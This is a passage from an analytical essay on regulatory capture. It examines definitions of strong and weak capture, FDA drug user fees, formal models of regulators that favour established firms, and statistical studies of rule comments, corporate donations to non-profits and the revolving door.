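The grade is also a poor measure of how much control the industry had. Carpenter and Moss accept that a regulation can be "motivated wholly by service to the industry's interests" and still be weakly captured. If the factory owners had dictated every line of the rule worth 40, it would still prevent accidents. If a rule would have been worth only 5 without capture, a small concession that lowers its value to the public by 8 is enough to make the capture strong. Carpenter and Moss describe the extent of the influence separately, as "pervasive" or "limited", and expect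 pervasive capture to be strong usually, but not always.

Carpenter later used the same words for a different scale, in an essay for The Regulatory Review's series *Rooting Out Regulatory Capture* (2016) that ProMarket republished. There, capture is strong when industry effectively writes and carries out the policy, and weaker when industry pushes the agency some way from the statute's purpose. Carpenter's example of weak capture is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices. On this scale the rule that the factory owners dictated would be strongly captured, although it is worth 40 and the 2014 definition makes it weak. Readers who see an agency called "strongly captured" therefore need to know whether the writer measured the harm or the industry's control, because only a measurement of harm helps decide whether to abolish the agency.

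### Blocking a rule and weakening one

An industry that wants less regulation can block a new rule or weaken an existing one. The public may lose the same protection either way, but the evidence will look very different.

Weakening usually lets an investigator compare the old text with the new, or the number of inspections, fines and exemptions before and after a change of policy. Blocking may leave no rule to examine. If an agency never acts, the traces include unanswered petitions, missed statutory deadlines and abandoned drafts. Delay leaves dates, such as when an agency sent a proposal for review and when it came back. If the legislature underfunds the agency, the investigator can compare the budget the agency asked for with the one it got, and look for lobbying over the shortfall.

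Shapiro's essay *Old and New Capture* distinguishes the old capture, in which regulators work for the industry, from the new capture, in which procedural requirements and budget cuts stop regulators who are trying to serve the public. Important American regulations typically take four to eight years or longer to complete. The remedies for the two kinds of capture can conflict, because many cures for the old capture are procedural, such as disclosure requirements and conflict-of-interest rules, whereas the new capture calls for fewer procedures and more money.

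Shapiro's new capture does not automatically meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. He puts much of the blame on Congress, which he suspects of cutting budgets to slow regulation. But legislators may want less regulation because their voters do, so the industry's part in the cuts would still need proof.

Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, leaves a much better record. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Each ruling is dated and written down, and the state laws show what those institutions would otherwise have had to obey. Preemption can cancel existing state rules as well as prevent new ones.

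Carpenter and Moss compare a captured regulation with its absence, which need not mean an unregulated market. Suppose a captured federal rule worth 40 to the public displaces state rules that would have been worth 60. Measured against an unregulated market, the federal rule is weakly captured. But repealing it would bring back the state rules and leave the public better off by 20, so by Carpenter and Moss's baseline it is strongly captured.

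Some contributors to the 2014 volume want outsiders to examine agencies' inaction more often. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want the White House office that reviews major regulations to review failures to regulate as well, and Elizabeth Magill suggests that courts could review more of these failures. Either reform would make agencies write down why they had not acted, which might prevent some capture and would give investigators a record they often lack.

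### Drug approval and user fees

The best-developed argument for corrosive capture concerns the FDA, which decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States. In *Corrosive Capture?* (2014), a chapter on the agency, Carpenter grants that such a regulator is an obvious candidate for capture because it can keep products off the market and supervises an industry with worldwide sales approaching $1 trillion.

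The evidence for entry-barrier capture is nevertheless poor. Drug companies fought the laws that gave the agency its main powers, and Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the American Medical Association had also strongly opposed many of those powers. Approval times look more suspicious at first. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) found that drugs arriving later in a market waited longer for approval. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order was associated with about 3.6 extra months. Under Stigler's method of looking for the winners, this advantage for early entrants would count as a sign of capture.

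But the advantage for early drugs depended heavily on the disease and not on which company had applied. That is more consistent with an agency responding to patients who badly want a first treatment than with one protecting favoured firms. A formal model of drug approval can produce a similar advantage without any capture. The advantage also did not change after 1992, when companies began paying for reviews.

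Carpenter takes the case for corrosion more seriously, and it rests largely on those payments. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays a fee when it applies for approval of a new drug. Congress has to renew the law every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate in private over how the agency will use the money, and they send Congress the result in a "commitment letter". The latest letter committed the agency to more than 200 new staff and new kinds of meetings where companies can talk to reviewers earlier, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Fees made up over 70% of the agency's human-drug budget in fiscal 2025, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026).

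According to Wallach, Carpenter is sympathetic in his chapter to the idea that this dependence let the industry "shape the conversation about how drugs ought to be regulated", and that hurried, lax reviews followed. Carpenter also considers other explanations. Patients had their own reasons to want faster approval, most urgently during the AIDS crisis, when people were dying without an effective treatment. If the agency sped up for their sake, that would have pleased the drug companies too.

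Later evidence shows more clearly what the negotiations have produced. Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, concluded that most of the policy changes made through the fee laws had favoured the industry. The changes lowered regulatory standards, shortened approval times and gave companies a larger role in the agency's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues think the companies may have an advantage in the negotiations because the agency needs their money, the law requires their participation, and Congress must pass each renewal in time to keep the funds flowing.

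The public has separate meetings with the agency, but these are a weak counterweight. Ziaks and colleagues studied the minutes of 22 of these meetings and concluded that they were mainly listening sessions. In the most recent completed round, 45 of the 54 attendees they classified had ties to the drug industry. A patient group can take a company's grant and still disagree with the company, so the ties don't prove that anyone spoke for the industry, but the agency heard from few people without them.

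Critics also point to individual drugs. Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) describes how the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug with an initial list price of $56,000 a year, against the advice of its expert committee. Its maker later withdrew the drug. Elevidys, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, failed to meet the main goals of its final trial. The agency's reviewers objected that the data did not support claims that it worked for all the patients it was meant for, but an official overruled them. The agency later restricted the drug after two teenagers who had taken it died of liver failure.

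These may well have been bad decisions, but they are ambiguous evidence about whether the fees corrupted judgement. Fees pay for much of the review staff, so if they did, one might expect the reviewers to give in first. In the Elevidys case the reviewers did not, and the pressure or the error came from higher up. The official may have been too close to the industry, or may have believed that patients with a fatal disease should be free to take a larger risk.

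The fees have also done some good. The Petrie-Flom Center credits them with eliminating the agency's backlog of applications, and American Action Forum's *Primer* reports faster and more predictable decisions, along with more monitoring of drugs after approval. Delay harms patients when the drug works, so shortening a review does not necessarily go against the public interest. Lower standards of evidence are a better sign of corrosion, but judging them still requires weighing the patients helped by early access against those harmed by drugs that fail.

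The evidence of industry action is therefore stronger here than in most capture claims, because the law includes the companies in the negotiations and the commitment letter records what they agreed. The evidence of harm and causation is less complete, because nobody has observed the same agency with the same workload and public funding. The Trump administration laid off nearly 3,500 of the agency's employees in July 2025, which will make that comparison even harder. If reviews get worse now, the fees will be only one possible cause.

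Even critics of the fees generally want the agency to survive. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills calls user fees "inherently corrupting" and wants taxpayers' money to replace them entirely. This is the right kind of remedy for weak capture because it would remove the channel of influence and keep the regulator, but it works only if Congress supplies the money. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) warns that budget cuts could force the agency to return the fees it already collects. If the agency lost the fees and got nothing in their place, it would be more independent of the industry but less able to do its job.

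### From capture to deregulation

Many writers have gone straight from a finding of capture to a call for deregulation. Carpenter and Moss's main recent example is *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), by the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues, which studied the rules for starting a business in many countries. As Carpenter and Moss describe it, the article treated regulation as either good and serving the public or bad and captured by a few people. It found that strict entry rules brought no visible social benefits, and that politicians and bureaucrats seemed to gain the most from them.

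The article did not explicitly recommend repeal. But Djankov and colleagues at the World Bank later set up a programme that urged governments to make it easier to start a business and tracked their reforms. Carpenter and Moss regard this as a revealing example of analysis turning into advocacy.

The evidence could not support a general case against entry rules. Suppose a country has four rules, three worth -20 each and one worth 40, for an average of -5. Repealing all four would gain 20, but repealing only the three harmful ones would gain 60. The finding about who benefited also doesn't quite fit regulatory capture. If officials keep a rule because it brings them bribes or power, they are abusing their office, and the regulated firms may be the victims.

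Still, a government can have good reason to repeal a rule without knowing whether anyone captured it. This is why Wallach's reply, which uses the example of 1970s deregulation making flying and trucking cheaper, is strong. Drawing on Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's history of the period, Wallach adds that the heads of the accused commissions came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves. Congress followed, and the industries resisted surprisingly little. That counts against the view that airlines and truckers firmly controlled their regulators, but it doesn't reduce the benefits of repeal.

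Repeal suited those entry controls because even a well-designed board for deciding which airlines could fly where would probably have been little better than no board. Factory safety is different because the unregulated market leaves a problem that a good rule could solve. In the worked example, repealing the toothless rule gains 10 but forgoes the other 100 that a good rule would gain.

Replacement is better than repeal there if the transition costs less than 100 and the new rule turns out as planned. It may not, because the companies that weakened the old rule will also lobby over the new one. If they reduce its value to 40, replacement gains 50 instead of 110, before transition costs. Replacement is then still better than repeal unless the transition costs more than 40.

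## Formal models: why a rule that favours industry does not prove capture

Anyone grading the harm done by capture must first establish that capture occurred. Stigler inferred it from who gained and who lost. In a 1975 note on his theory, he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". An economist who follows this rule doesn't need lobbyists' letters or the minutes of meetings. The best reply has come from mathematical models in which established firms benefit even though no industry controls the regulator.

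### Reading purpose from results

Viscusi's comment on the cotton-dust limits follows Stigler's rule closely. The limits protected the large textile firms from newcomers, so he presumed this was why the firms had stopped talking about changing them.

Sunk costs could also explain the silence. A mill that has already paid for its ventilation can't get the money back if the limits are repealed, so it has little reason to lobby for repeal even if no newcomer is thinking of entering the industry. Viscusi's wording is also more cautious than Stigler's rule. He says the firms have "a strong vested interest" in keeping the regulation, but not that they persuaded the regulator to keep it. Anyone who reads the passage as a finding of capture has to assume that they did, without evidence.

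Stigler said it would count against his theory if a group with a lot to gain and low costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. This is a real test if a researcher measures the gains and costs before looking at who won. A researcher who looks at the outcome first can easily treat a victory as proof that the winners were well organised.

Noll warned that a search for winners nearly always succeeds, and he called this "the lurking danger of tautology" in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote with approval. Suppose a city requires hotels to install sprinklers. Sprinkler manufacturers gain, as do large hotels that already have sprinklers, and both probably have trade associations. If the city had decided against sprinklers, the owners of old hotels would have gained, and they probably have a trade association too, so someone applying Stigler's rule would infer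 capture from either decision.

### The decision nobody observes

A list of winners also does not show what the regulator would have decided without the industry's action. Coglianese points out that influence, unlike lobbying, is not observable.

Suppose an agency proposes to limit a pollutant to 20 parts per million, companies lobby against the proposal, and the final limit is 30. The lobbying did not necessarily cause the increase. The agency may have received better data in the meantime that would have led it to 30 anyway, or it may have wanted 30 all along and proposed 20 to leave room for bargaining. Comparing the two limits can also miss influence, because officials who expect a fight may propose 30 at the outset and never change it.

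Whether an industry gains from a rule also depends on what the rule is compared with. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to adopt rules that cost the industry billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than if it had kept quiet, but worse off than with no regulation. If the stricter rules would have cost far more than they were worth, the public may be better off as well.

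Apart from the occasional natural experiment, researchers can't see how a rule would have turned out without the lobbyists. In a formal model, however, they can set the industry's influence to zero and work out what the regulator would do. If the regulator still favours certain firms, then favouring them can't be enough to prove capture.

### A regulator that learns

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) applied this method to new drug approvals. Larger and older companies tended to get faster decisions from the FDA. Mary Olson, for example, had found shorter approval times for companies with more employees and more applications. Under Stigler's rule, that looks like capture. Carpenter asked whether the pattern would still appear if all companies had equal political influence and equally good products.

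The regulator in his model wants to protect its reputation for keeping the public safe. It watches trials in which a drug either harms patients or doesn't. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

X(t) = µt + σz(t).

Here µ (mu) is the drug's true danger, the average rate at which it harms people. The rest is noise from the random term z(t), which has an average of zero and a variance of *t*. A larger σ (sigma) makes the trials noisier. Because of this noise, a safe drug can look dangerous for a while, or a dangerous one harmless.

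The regulator begins with an expectation about drugs in general: their danger averages *m*, with a variance of *s*. It updates this expectation by Bayes' rule as results arrive. If the observed harm by time *t* is *x*, its estimate of the danger is

(m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²),

and its remaining uncertainty, measured as a variance, is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²).

Suppose *m* is 5, *s* and σ² are both 4, and the trials show harm at a steady rate of 2 a year. The estimated danger falls from 5 to 3.5 after one year and to 2.75 after three. The variance falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1.

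Approving the drug brings a political payoff, *A*, because patients and companies want it. Approval also damages the regulator's reputation at the rate µ for as long as the drug harms people. If the regulator discounts the future at the rate δ, approval is worthwhile when µ is below δA. The decision is hard to reverse because a recall would not restore the regulator's reputation once everyone had seen it approve a harmful drug.

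With δA at 4, a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour approval after one year, when the estimated danger is 3.5. But there would still be about a 36% chance that the true danger was above 4. After three years of the same results, the chance would be about 11%. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, and Carpenter's regulator approves a drug only when its estimated danger falls to a stricter cutoff:

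cutoff = δA − [S(t)²/(2σ²)] × F″.

*F* is the value of keeping the decision open, and F″ measures how sharply that value curves as the estimated danger changes. The whole subtracted term reflects the value of waiting. As the uncertainty S(t) shrinks, the regulator learns less from further trials, and the cutoff rises towards δA. Some drugs never reach the cutoff, so the regulator never approves them, though it doesn't formally reject them either. Carpenter compares this to the FDA's practice of calling a drug "not approvable" while letting the company submit more data.

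### Why familiar firms wait less

So far, all companies in the model are identical. Carpenter next assumes that some companies make safer drugs than others, and that the regulator learns which ones from their earlier products. In his formula, the variance of the regulator's estimate for a company is 1 if the company is new, 1/2 if it has one approved drug, and 1/10 if it has nine (ignoring any drugs still under review). A regulator that starts with less uncertainty has less reason to wait, so it applies a higher cutoff. Large companies submit more drugs, so the regulator becomes familiar with them sooner.

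This advantage can outweigh a poor safety record, up to a point, as in this two-period example, which is much simpler than Carpenter's model. The regulator's payoff is 6 minus the product's danger if it approves the product, and 0 if it rejects it. Waiting lowers the payoff by 0.5 and reveals the danger exactly. The regulator knows from long experience that a familiar firm's product has a danger of 5. A newcomer's product is equally likely to have a danger of 0 or 8, so its expected danger is only 4.

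Approving the familiar firm's product now is worth 1. If the regulator waited, it would learn nothing and end up with 0.5. Approving the newcomer's product now is worth 2 on average. But if the regulator waits, it can approve the product if the danger is 0, for a gain of 6, and reject it if the danger is 8. That is worth 3 on average, or 2.5 after subtracting 0.5 for the delay. So the regulator approves the familiar firm's product at once and makes the newcomer wait, even though it expects the familiar firm's product to be more dangerous.

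Now suppose that the familiar firm has captured the regulator, so the regulator adds 3 to the value of each approval for that firm. The table compares this regulator with the uncaptured one and shows the value of the best choice in brackets.

| Product | Neutral regulator | Captured regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar firm, danger 5 | Approve now (1) | Approve now (4) |
| Newcomer, danger 0 or 8 | Wait (2.5) | Wait (2.5) |
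| Familiar firm, danger 7 | Reject (0) | Approve now (2) |

If the familiar firm's danger is 5, both regulators make the same decisions. This is an example of observational equivalence, in which two different causes predict the same observable pattern, so a researcher cannot use the pattern to tell which cause is at work. The regulators differ only when the danger is 7. To use that difference, a researcher would need to know how dangerous the product really was, which the regulator had to learn from long experience. In his later chapter on detecting capture, Carpenter complains that few studies had ruled out explanations like this one, in which an agency has sensible reasons to treat firms differently.

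The example also shows that familiarity doesn't always help a firm. A neutral regulator rejects the firm with a known danger of 7, while the newcomer still has an even chance of approval. Carpenter's result concerns how long products wait if they are eventually approved. He notes the economist Avinash Dixit's warning that less uncertainty does not always produce a quicker decision, and replies that the trials in his model are equally noisy for every product.

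That reply may be incomplete. When the regulator knows little about a company, each trial result moves its estimate further, so a newcomer could sometimes reach the cutoff sooner. The general result may therefore need more conditions than he gives it. But one plausible case of a neutral regulator favouring an established firm is enough to refute Stigler's rule, and the two-period example provides one.

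### Why early drugs wait less

Carpenter also finds that the first drugs for a disease tend to win approval faster than later ones. This helps large companies if, as he suggests, they can more easily afford to enter new markets early. The explanation lies in the payoff from approval, which depends on how many patients still lack a treatment. Leaving aside the company's own influence and any drugs the regulator expects later, the payoff from the *N*th drug for a disease is

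L × ψ × γ_N × (1 − γ_1) × … × (1 − γ_(N−1)).

*L* is the number of people with the disease, ψ (psi) measures how much political pressure they and their allies exert, and each γ (gamma) is the share of patients a drug cures. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and each drug cures half of those still ill. The first drug cures 50,000 people, the second 25,000 and the third 12,500. The regulator becomes willing to wait longer as the payoff falls, and the payoff falls most between the first drug and the second.

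A better drug can still have a longer wait. If the second drug cures 60% of patients instead of 50%, it helps 30,000 people, compared with the 50,000 the first one helped. A very large improvement reverses the order. If the first drug cures 10% and the second 90%, the second helps 81,000 people and the first 10,000.

The model assumes that patients stop pressing the regulator once they have a drug that works, even if a better or cheaper one is awaiting approval. Carpenter defends this with the history of AIDS drugs. Activists swamped the FDA's headquarters while the agency was reviewing a drug called ddI. To protest the high price of another drug, AZT, they instead chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

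Calling this regulator neutral slightly overstates its impartiality. It has no favourite companies, but it would approve a drug faster for a well-organised group of patients than for an equally large, unorganised group with the same needs. A regulator can therefore serve some of the public badly even if industry has not captured it.

The explanations lead to some different predictions. If familiarity explains large companies' advantage, most of that advantage should disappear when researchers compare companies with the same number of past applications. If pressure from patients explains the advantage of early drugs, that advantage should vary with how well the patients are organised. The later finding that early drugs' advantage depended heavily on the disease, and not on the company, fits patient pressure better than capture.

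Capture and neutral learning can also occur together. When Carpenter gives some companies more political influence in the model, entering a market early helps them even more. Removing that influence would still leave companies on unequal terms, because the regulator would know some better than others.

### Influence that improves a rule

The models so far show that firms can benefit from a regulator they haven't influenced. The public can also benefit from a regulator that an industry has influenced. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai 2016) models capture as a change in the regulator's preferences that an industry spends resources to bring about. Some of the industry's efforts only win the regulator over, while others also produce information that reduces uncertainty about policy, as a careful study of a proposed rule might.

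The chance to win the regulator over gives the industry a reason to pay for the study. A regulator who shares the politicians' aims and is immune to influence may therefore know too little to carry out those aims. Tai concludes that politicians do better with a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than they are, but is open to influence that comes with useful information.

Suppose the politicians' loss is the square of the distance between their aims and the regulator's, plus the uncertainty about how the rule will work. In this invented example, the uncertainty is 9 without the industry's study and 2 with it. The study also comes with lobbying that moves a persuadable regulator two units toward the industry.

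- An immune regulator keeps the politicians' aims but gets no study, for a loss of 9.
- A persuadable regulator who starts with the politicians' aims gets the study and moves two units away from them, for a loss of 2² + 2 = 6.
- A persuadable regulator who starts two units stricter ends up sharing the politicians' aims and has the study, for a loss of 2.

A historian studying the stricter regulator would find that the industry had lobbied, that the regulator's views had moved toward the industry's, and that the final rule was softer than the regulator had first wanted. The politicians could still have got the best rule available. If their aims matched the public interest, this would be capture in Tai's sense but not in Carpenter and Moss's, which requires a shift away from the public interest. Tai illustrates the model with two rulemakings by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American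 regulator of financial markets, but two cases are too few to show how often lobbying improves rules.

### Regulators who depend on firms

A regulator may have to rely on firms because nobody else understands the subject. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2014) starts from the debate over financial reform after the 2007–2009 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, while their opponents wanted the government to stay out. The Dodd-Frank Act instead left the industry's basic structure alone and strengthened the regulators' powers and capacity. That approach works only if regulators can understand what the banks are doing.

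In McCarty's model, complexity gives firms "expertise rents", or gains from knowing more than the regulator. Wallach summarises the result as firms effectively dictating the terms of complex regulation, and a legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with them. In McCarty's later model, from *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the agency is even more dependent because it can learn about policy only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. Appointing a tougher agency has a drawback, because a firm invests less in regulating itself if it expects the agency to use that work against it.

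A researcher studying such an industry would find that the rules suited the firms best where the subject was most technical. Under Stigler's rule, the researcher would attribute this to the firms' political power, but in the model the firms' knowledge can produce the same pattern without bribes or campaign money. Whether it also counts as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition depends on what the firms did and intended. A bank might meet the definition if it deliberately made its products hard to understand so that regulators would defer to it, but it would not if it simply worked in a difficult field.

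Wallach argues that the results of the 2014 model depend on two highly questionable assumptions: that an agency can learn what a regulation will do if it spends enough money, and that firms fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. The financial crisis gives good reason to doubt the second, since many banks lost heavily on mortgage investments they had misjudged. If firms don't understand these costs, an agency that relies on firms for information will adopt their mistakes along with their preferences, which makes an agency sympathetic to industry a worse choice for the legislature. And if spending more can't reveal what a regulation will do, a larger budget won't make the agency independent.

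Wallach also points out that complexity is a ready excuse when evidence of the mechanism is hard to find. Anyone using the model to accuse a real agency of capture should therefore measure complexity separately and check whether outcomes favour firms more as it increases.

Officials may also favour firms to protect their own careers. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes economist Clare Leaver's model, in which a firm may "squawk", or complain publicly, about a tough decision. Less able regulators know their information is poor and a complaint could make them look incompetent, so they lean toward generous decisions. More able regulators are more willing to be tough, because a good tough decision shows their competence, but they also become more cautious as reputation matters more.

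This case is hard to classify because the regulator is protecting their career while responding to a threat from the firm. A firm that complained strategically to get softer rules might be attempting capture, but if it complained only about real mistakes, an accountable agency ought to allow that.

### What a model can prove

Stigler's rule is that if a policy favours certain firms, somebody intended it to. A coherent, reasonably plausible model in which the same policy arises for another reason is enough to prove that this inference is invalid. Using a model to diagnose a particular agency is much harder, because the model's assumptions have to be true of that agency.

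Carpenter, for instance, assumes that the regulator remembers every company's history perfectly, although real officials leave and take some of their knowledge with them. He accepts that the advantage of familiarity may not hold if a first impression of a company affects how officials interpret everything they learn about it later. He also assumes that companies don't tailor their submissions to the regulator's standards.

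Carpenter argues that even if companies did adjust, some uncertainty about product quality would remain, so the regulator would still have a reason to wait. If companies submitted only good products, the regulator would have little to learn by waiting and would start approving everything immediately. Companies would then submit bad products too.

None of this clears the FDA of capture. The 2004 model shows that an uncaptured agency could approve large companies' drugs faster, but the FDA might do so because of learning, capture or both. The model also leaves out the user fees companies pay for reviews, which are the basis of the better-developed case against the agency.

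A policy that favours industry can still be evidence of capture, provided captured agencies are more likely to adopt it than uncaptured ones. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an industry has captured an agency, and then learns that the agency's rules favour established firms. If captured and uncaptured agencies were equally likely to write such rules, the chance would stay at 30%. If all captured agencies wrote them but only half of uncaptured agencies did, it would rise to about 46%. A theoretical model can't show how often real uncaptured agencies favour established firms. Estimating that takes the kind of detailed empirical work that Moss and Carpenter see increasingly replacing the field's early focus on models.

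## Statistical studies of comments, careers and regulators' decisions

Much of this work starts from public comments on draft rules. American agencies must respond to the main points they raise, which leaves a dated record of who asked for what and what the agency did next.

### Comments and final rules

In *A Bias toward Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed about 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

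The same pattern appears later, when the White House budget office reviews rules that agencies have written. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

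These studies document what the industry did, and its intent is hardly in doubt, since a company that asks for a softer rule presumably wants one. The evidence that the industry's actions caused the change is weaker. According to *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, groups may decide whether to mobilise based on how likely they think they are to win. Suppose companies comment heavily on 50 rules that an agency is already inclined to soften, and it softens 30 of them. They ignore another 50 that it is not inclined to soften, and it softens 5. The agency would then have softened 60% of the rules that drew heavy comment and 10% of the others, even if the comments had no effect.

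Companies can also win more often because they say more. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, in The Regulatory Review, cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 Environmental Protection Agency proceedings on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings. If firms make 90 of every 100 well-supported suggestions and the agency accepts half from each group, firms get 45 changes and everyone else gets 5. The agency has not favoured anyone in that case, though the result may well be bad for the public.

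In her chapter on the Department of Transportation, *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013), Susan Webb Yackee tried to determine whether influence amounted to capture. She defines capture as control of an agency's policy decisions by a subset of outside people or organisations, and treats influence as necessary but not sufficient for capture.

That distinction is the closest thing to a reply to Wallach's objection that she can't tell capture from winning the argument. Because she requires the influence to be consistent, a company that wins once wouldn't count as having captured the regulator, but one that wins repeatedly because it knows the most about brakes still could.

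Researchers could remove the names from the comments and have engineers rate the evidence in each one. They could then check whether the agency accepted weak arguments from companies more often than equally weak arguments from others. That pattern would be evidence of favouritism, unlike a count of how often companies got their way.

*Failure to Capture* examines a later rule from the same department, a major 2015 rule on railway tank cars, and reaches the very different conclusion that businesses don't routinely have anything close to systematic control of rulemaking. It finds several limits on what business could achieve. But one prominent rule is weak evidence about rulemaking in general, as are a few years of rules from one department.

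### Gifts to non-profits

Companies can also get others to comment. An agency has good reason to discount what a company says about its own costs, and may give more weight to a charity or research institute that agrees with the company. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether corporate donations were behind such agreement. They matched the tax filings of corporate foundations, which list every grant above $5,000, to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Their data cover 892 large companies and 11,002 non-profits that had received a foundation grant and commented at least once.

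Bertrand and colleagues found that after receiving a gift, a non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor had also commented on. They compared each pair of donor and recipient with the same pair at other times, so a long-standing shared interest in aviation, for example, cannot explain the increase. Recipients' comments also resembled the donor's more closely than other non-profits' comments on the same rule did, and the resemblance was greatest in the year after the gift.

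Comments with similar content can still disagree, so the researchers also compared how negative the comments were by counting negative words. Donors and recipients were no further apart in tone than other pairs, which is evidence against the non-profits having used the same words to attack their donors. They were also no closer in tone, so the result gives little support to the idea that donors had bought agreement, although a count of negative words is a crude measure of someone's position.

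Bertrand and colleagues also compared donors' comments with the agencies' published discussions of the rules. When a recent recipient of a donor's money had commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion was closer to the donor's comment by 16% of a standard deviation, or 11% after adjusting for the commenter's usual style. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the 16% difference would move a typical comment from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. At agencies that regularly name commenters, the discussion also cited the donor about a third more often. Across all agencies, the citation estimates were much smaller, and some were not statistically significant.

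Bertrand and colleagues used the discussion, which explains the rule but isn't the rule itself, because a change to the legal text may be a single word, which their method would miss. But an agency can discuss a company's argument at length in order to reject it, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure may show only that the company got the regulator's attention. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) use plagiarism-detection software to look for commenters' wording in the final rules. This is a more direct measure, though an agency may copy a sentence because it is a good one.

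A change in a rule's text can still leave the question of capture open, as one case in *Hall of Mirrors* shows. Wells Fargo objected that a draft of the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' speculative trading, would make banks check their compliance transaction by transaction. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a Wells Fargo grant, also complained that the draft was too complex. The regulators replaced "purchase or sale" with a reference to the trading desk's overall "underwriting position", saying that several commenters had been confused about what the draft required. Wells Fargo got a change it wanted, but the grant may have had nothing to do with it, and the new wording may have been better.

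The general pattern could arise because non-profits change what they say in return for money, which Bertrand and colleagues call "comments for sale", or because companies fund groups that already agree with them, so that those groups can afford to comment. The second explanation is more innocent, but the funding can still mislead an agency. Suppose ten charities hold views on a rule, two of them side with the company, and none can afford to comment. If the company funds those two, the agency hears only from them, and they appear independent.

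Statistics can't show why a foundation made a grant, but a few companies left documents that do. The Mobil Foundation's 1994 budget included a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most grants. According to the budget, one recipient, the Academy of Natural Sciences, had the potential "to challenge the EPA behind-the-scenes" on whether sound science supported a proposed law. A Monsanto executive, writing about defending the company's weedkiller Roundup, said the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background". These documents are far better evidence of intent than the timing of a gift.

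The most complete case comes from Florida. The utility Florida Power and Light gave $225,000 to the state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Its donations doubled in 2014, while the company was pressing the state to weaken energy-efficiency goals. That year the conference filed comments taken word for word from the company's lobbying material. The state commission cited those comments when it cut the goals by 90%, and the organisation's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. This evidence comes close to meeting the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test. One would still have to argue that the old goals served the public better, and that the commission would have kept them if it had heard only from the utilities.

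The documents and the statistics mostly concern different events, though. A state commission made the Florida decision, so it isn't in the federal data, and nobody has documents like Mobil's for most of the companies in that data. The federal data suggest that gifts and comments often go together, and the documents prove that some companies gave to gain influence. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. If that is about right, most gifts are not attempts at influence, and an investigator who finds a gift still has to find out why the company made it.

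### Officials who plan to leave

A company can also influence officials through the jobs they hope to get later. The simplest studies of the revolving door look at what officials do just before they leave office. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) quotes a finding that federal communications commissioners who went on to work in the industry increased their support for it by nearly 11% in their last year in office. It also summarises Katic and Kim (2024), who found that firms do better with a regulator who later joins them, mostly just before the move.

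The timing matters because an official who had always sympathised with the industry would probably have favoured it all along. But an official who becomes disillusioned with regulation might start voting with the industry and looking for another job in the same year, without either causing the other.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2025) used salaries to identify officials who want to remain free to take industry jobs. Federal law places extra restrictions on what officials can do after leaving government if their salary is above a certain threshold. An official who hopes for an industry job therefore has a reason to stay just below it, even if that means turning down a raise. Suppose we would normally expect 100 officials in each $1,000 salary band near the threshold. If the band just below has 130 and the band just above has 70, about 30 officials have probably held their pay down.

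Charles-Cadogan reports that Kalmenovitz and colleagues searched the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found a significant cluster of this kind. They looked in particular at agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent dealings with high-paying industries, where they estimate that 49% of regulators respond to the incentive. Those regulators give up an estimated 7.4% of the pay they could have earned, which is nearly $12,000 a year on a potential salary of $160,000.

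This is strong evidence that many regulators value an outside job, since it is hard to think of another reason to stop just short of that salary. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that regulators who go through the revolving door start fewer enforcement actions and write rules that cost less to comply with. This is weaker evidence that the prospect of an outside job makes regulators lenient, because people who choose to keep an industry job open may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For example, they may have thought most rules too expensive before they considered leaving. A rule that costs less to comply with may also be better, if it protects people equally well.

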